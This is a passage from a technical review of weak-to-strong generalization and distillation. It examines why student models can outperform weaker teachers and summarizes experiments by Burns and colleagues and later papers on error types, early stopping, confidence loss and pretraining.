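Whether an error counts as random therefore depends on the student as well as the teacher. A trained teacher gives the same answer every time, so its errors always follow some rule. *weak to strong generalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares them to typos in a textbook, which a reader treats as noise if they can't model the process behind them. It also points out that emulating an old games console takes a computer much more powerful than the console, so a student may have to be much stronger than its teacher to imitate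 it faithfully. On this argument, a modestly stronger student is fairly safe from copying errors, but a vastly stronger one may not be, because extra capacity gives it more ways to represent the teacher's mistakes as well as the truth.

### Which explanations survive a weak teacher

The **regularization** explanation still applies, but in a weaker form. The theorem of Mobahi and colleagues requires a shared kernel and shared inputs, which a small teacher and a large student generally lack. The student still fits the teacher's predictions more closely in its own strong directions than in its weak ones, whether because of a penalty, early stopping or a shortage of inputs. This helps if the teacher's errors lie mostly in the student's weak directions, but recognizing snow may well be one of the strong ones.

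**Mixing with true labels** isn't possible here because there are none, so nobody can compute the teacher's residual. The rule that links the sign of the best weight to the slope of the teacher's error also relies on shared inputs. A developer with a small labeled set can still mix the outputs of the trained teacher and student, as Dang and colleagues propose. The formula for the best mixture of two models holds for models of any size.

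The averaging step behind **denoising** still applies when the teacher is much smaller than the student, but its key assumption is doubtful. In the models of Das and Sanghavi and of Jeong and Chung, the student has no feature that separates the mislabeled examples of a class from the rest. Human labeling mistakes may come close to meeting this assumption. A small model is more likely to fail on a recognizable kind of example, such as long sentences or unusual camera angles, and a stronger student can recognize those examples too.

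The general idea of **multi-view features** still applies when the teacher is much smaller than the student, but the calculation that error is halved does not. That calculation depends on which features each random start favors, and a small teacher may miss the same hard features from every start. If there are no true labels for a first stage of training, the student's own features have to come from pretraining, as in Moniri and Hassani's third model. If the student has such features, combining them with the teacher's could help more than in self-distillation, because the two sets overlap less.

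The proofs in this section offer little evidence on dark knowledge. Most are about regression or two classes, so they show only that a student can outperform a weak teacher without information about class similarity. In Menon and colleagues' bound, the term for inaccurate teacher probabilities is probably larger for a weak teacher. The weak teacher's ranking of the wrong classes may be more reliable than its probabilities, since teachers of different sizes largely agree on which classes are similar.

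**Flatness** plays no part in the proofs with fixed features and squared loss, because the labels don't affect the curvature. They could affect it in deep networks, but comparing the teacher's curvature with the student's would mean little, because the trace sums curvature over all the weights and the student has many more of them. A useful comparison would be between the student and a second network of the same size, trained on true labels for the same inputs.

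## Experiments with small teachers and large students

Experiments have varied three factors that the student's gain depends on in the proofs about weak teachers: the kind of errors the teacher makes, how long the student trains, and what it learned in pretraining.

### GPT-2-level teachers and GPT-4-level students

For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model on half of a labeled dataset and used it to label the other half. A larger model, the student, then trained on those labels alone. Another copy of the larger model trained on the true labels and served as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's position between teacher and ceiling:

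$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

In an image experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an early image network with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student was a linear classifier on top of a ResNet-50 pretrained without class labels. It reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on true labels, so the PGR is 4.1/7.1, or 58%. A student can have a lower PGR and still be more accurate. One that used a stronger pretrained network reached 64.2%, but its PGR was only 42% because it reached 74.9% with true labels.

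The PGR varied a lot between tasks. On 22 language benchmarks, all converted to yes-or-no questions, it was above 20% even for very weak teachers and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero for the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. On reward modeling (predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer), it was usually around 10%. Burns and colleagues could not explain these differences.

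Beating the teacher also doesn't prove that the student learned anything from it. In chess, fine-tuning on labels from very weak teachers made some students worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning.

The gap to the ceiling persists in later work. *Trust Functions* (2026) attributes it partly to students inheriting their teachers' systematic mistakes, and proposes using the teacher's internal activations to predict which of its labels to trust.

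### Students that improve and then overfit

Burns and colleagues tracked the student's accuracy on the true labels during training. When teacher and student were close in size, the student usually kept improving. When the student was much larger, it often improved at first and then got worse, well before finishing its first pass through the training set. Since it was not yet seeing examples a second time, the decline can't have come from memorizing their labels, and the student was probably learning errors that recur across examples. Stopping each student at its best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modeling, but finding that point requires true labels.

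This rise and fall supports proofs that early stopping filters out the teacher's errors, such as Oliveira and Paquette's. It also resembles one regime in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, where a student with plenty of data first corrects the teacher's labels but can then lose accuracy if it trains for too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against excessive training on weak labels, based on bounds on the student's error.

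The experiments gave less support to the proofs about penalties. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and limiting fine-tuning to low-rank updates, and none of these helped noticeably. These tests were preliminary and not fully tuned. Standard weight decay pulls weights towards zero, so it doesn't test Moniri and Hassani's result about a penalty that doesn't apply to a direction learned in pretraining.

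### Students trained on billions of tokens

If early stopping or a shortage of data produces the gain, enough training data should remove it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* tested this with language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students trained from scratch on their teachers' predictions alone, using 8 to 512 billion tokens of text that the teachers had not trained on. Students larger than their teachers reached a lower loss on real text than their teachers, but only when distillation data was limited. With more data, the students' loss rose until it matched the teachers'.

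A larger student can represent whatever function its teacher computes, and with enough examples it reproduces that function. According to the paper, this explains why the student eventually matches its teacher, but not how or why it does better before then. The scaling law in the title can't describe a student with a lower loss than its teacher's, because it defines the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a positive term. The evidence that a student can beat its teacher comes from the measured losses.

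Medvedev and colleagues predict this return to the teacher's level for very long training, while Zeinalpour and Najafi predict it once the new inputs completely determine the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite the result as support for their theory. However, more tokens mean both more inputs and more training steps, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Training on a fixed set of texts for different numbers of passes would distinguish between them.

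The result also fits the theorem of Charikar and colleagues, but it doesn't test their formula for the size of the gain.

### Adding the student's own predictions

Burns and colleagues' most effective method on the language tasks was a confidence loss, which mixes the student's own current answer into its target:

$$\xi\,(\text{teacher's prediction}) + (1-\xi)\,(\text{student's own answer, as a hard label})$$

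The weight $\xi$ on the teacher starts at 1 and falls over the first fifth of training to 0.25 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The remaining weight goes to the student's own favored answer, which counts as 1. Suppose the teacher assigns the right answer a probability of 30% and the student already favors it. With $\xi$ at 0.25, the target for that answer is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student no longer has to unlearn its correct answer.

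With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Small students did slightly worse with it. The loss reduced overfitting and mainly stopped students from copying the teacher's errors. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the labels it had trained on.

The shrinkage theorems don't cover this method, which is closer to Dong, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for noisy labels. The confidence loss works only if the student's early answers are often right, so the large gain suggests that the student had learned much of the task in pretraining.

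### Equally accurate teachers with different errors

Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error matters by training linear classifiers on a language model's features for a set of science questions. The teachers could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce every mistake. It barely improved on its teachers. They then replaced the teachers' labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the teachers' accuracy, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to one teacher's labels, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly that teacher's original accuracy.

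This is the clearest support for the averaging step in the denoising proofs, and for the limit on averaging illustrated by the example of dogs in snow. Li and Cai prove a similar point for linear students with several teachers in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026). In their example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the larger part of the teachers' error lies in a direction that the student can represent. They also show that a developer can't always tell from unlabeled data which situation applies.

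Fine-tuned language models behaved much the same way. With random label errors, students often improved throughout training. When the wrong labels were always on the longest questions, students learned the pattern and overfitted much faster. In an extreme case, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into every question, so students could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from around 80% to 4.6% with it.

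In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors than smaller ones did. This is limited evidence against the worry that a vastly stronger student might copy its teacher's errors, because none of these models had trained to predict what a small model would answer. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting human answers, which would make human errors easier to copy.

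### Teachers and students with different strengths

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether a student gains more from a teacher that makes different mistakes. They paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks, using the confidence loss. Before training, they measured how similar the two models' errors were:

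$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

For example, two models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 91% of the time instead, $\kappa$ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities as well as their top answers.

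Students gained more when their errors were less similar to the teacher's; the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, since a teacher that is far better than the untrained student at some task will also differ from it more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. They say they have not established causation.

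The correlation isn't evidence for complementary knowledge over denoising, because the variance formula in *Discrepancies are Virtue* predicts the same pattern. A second test distinguishes the two explanations better. If the student only removes errors from the teacher's labels, it can at best match a model trained on true labels, and it should fail where that model fails. Goel and colleagues therefore looked at the questions on which the teacher and the model trained on true labels disagreed.

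| Teacher | Ceiling model | Student's accuracy | Approximate share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 71.9% | 10.0% |
| right | wrong | 42.2% | 2.9% |

The shares follow from the reported accuracies. On average, the teacher answered 79.2% of questions correctly, the ceiling model answered 86.3% correctly, and at least one of the two was correct on 89.2%. The student averaged 82.5%.

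In the second row, the student was right on many questions that the ceiling model got wrong, which complementary knowledge predicts but pure denoising does not. This supports the general idea behind the multi-view theory, that a student can combine its own features with its teacher's. But the effect is only about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 7.2 for the first row. Some of it may also be chance, because a second model trained on the true labels would also be right on some of the questions the ceiling model got wrong. The 42.2% should be compared with that model's share.

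### How much pretraining the student needs

Several results from Burns and colleagues suggest that the student's gain depends on what it already represents. For reward modeling, they first trained the student on the text of the chatbot conversations, without the human preferences, and the PGR rose by about 10 to 20 points. In another test, a linear classifier trained on true labels reached 72% with a pretrained model's features and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on a weak teacher's labels, so training on imperfect labels had improved the features. A model fully fine-tuned on true labels reached 82%. The classifier result is close to Moniri and Hassani's theorem about feature learning and has the same limitation, since turning better features into better answers required true labels.

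Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied the amount of pretraining by using hundreds of checkpoints, versions saved during pretraining, of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their weak teachers, but those from later checkpoints succeeded, with a fairly sharp transition. Success also correlated with the degree to which the model represented concepts as directions in its activations. Both increase during pretraining, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Part of the transition is also unsurprising, because a barely pretrained model may do worse than the teacher even when trained on true labels.

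Their theory leads to the same conclusion in a model with one hard direction to learn. A student with random starting weights learns nothing useful even from true labels, while one that starts close enough to the right direction improves until the teacher's bias stops it. The proof guarantees this improvement only if the student starts within a maximum angle of the right direction, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the activation function. In simulations, students improved from up to about 50 degrees away. The theory predicts a plateau, so it doesn't explain why Burns and colleagues' students got worse after their peak.

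Pretraining isn't always necessary. The students in *Distillation Scaling Laws* started from scratch and still surpassed smaller teachers for a while. Yao and colleagues accept that strong regularization or differences in architecture can produce a gain without pretraining.

### Weak teachers alongside the original text

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) kept the original labels, which in pretraining are the words that come next in the text. They trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 teachers and six mixing weights from 0.2 to 1. The gains below are relative to ordinary pretraining, at the best weight for each measure. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better, so a gain in perplexity is a reduction.

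| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Perplexity, similar text | Perplexity, other kinds of text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 10 billion | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7 billion | 50 billion | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 0.7 billion | 300 billion | +0.9% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
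| 8 billion | 300 billion | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

In these experiments, a student larger than its teacher would usually outperform it even without distillation, so the interesting result is that a worse model's predictions can still help. The smaller gains in benchmark accuracy are doubtful. Lu and Liu trained two ordinary models at each of four sizes on 50 billion tokens, and at one size the two models' benchmark accuracies differed by 1.7%, more than the gain from any of the small teachers. On other kinds of text, models of the same size differed by at most about 0.6%, so the gains there are more convincing.

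The best weight on the teacher was usually 0.2 for the weakest teachers and 0.6 to 0.8 for the strongest, and pure distillation was generally worse than mixing. This agrees with the proofs in which the mixing weight is tuned for each teacher. It also fits the account of Menon and colleagues, since the next word in a text is one draw from several plausible ones. Randomness in the labels averages out over enough text, but a weak teacher's systematic errors don't, so a weak teacher should get little weight.

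The experiment in the row with 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens is close to self-distillation from a new random start, which language-model research has rarely tested. It isn't an exact match because the teacher and student were trained on different, partly overlapping samples from the same pool of text, so some of the gain may come from text that only the teacher was trained on.
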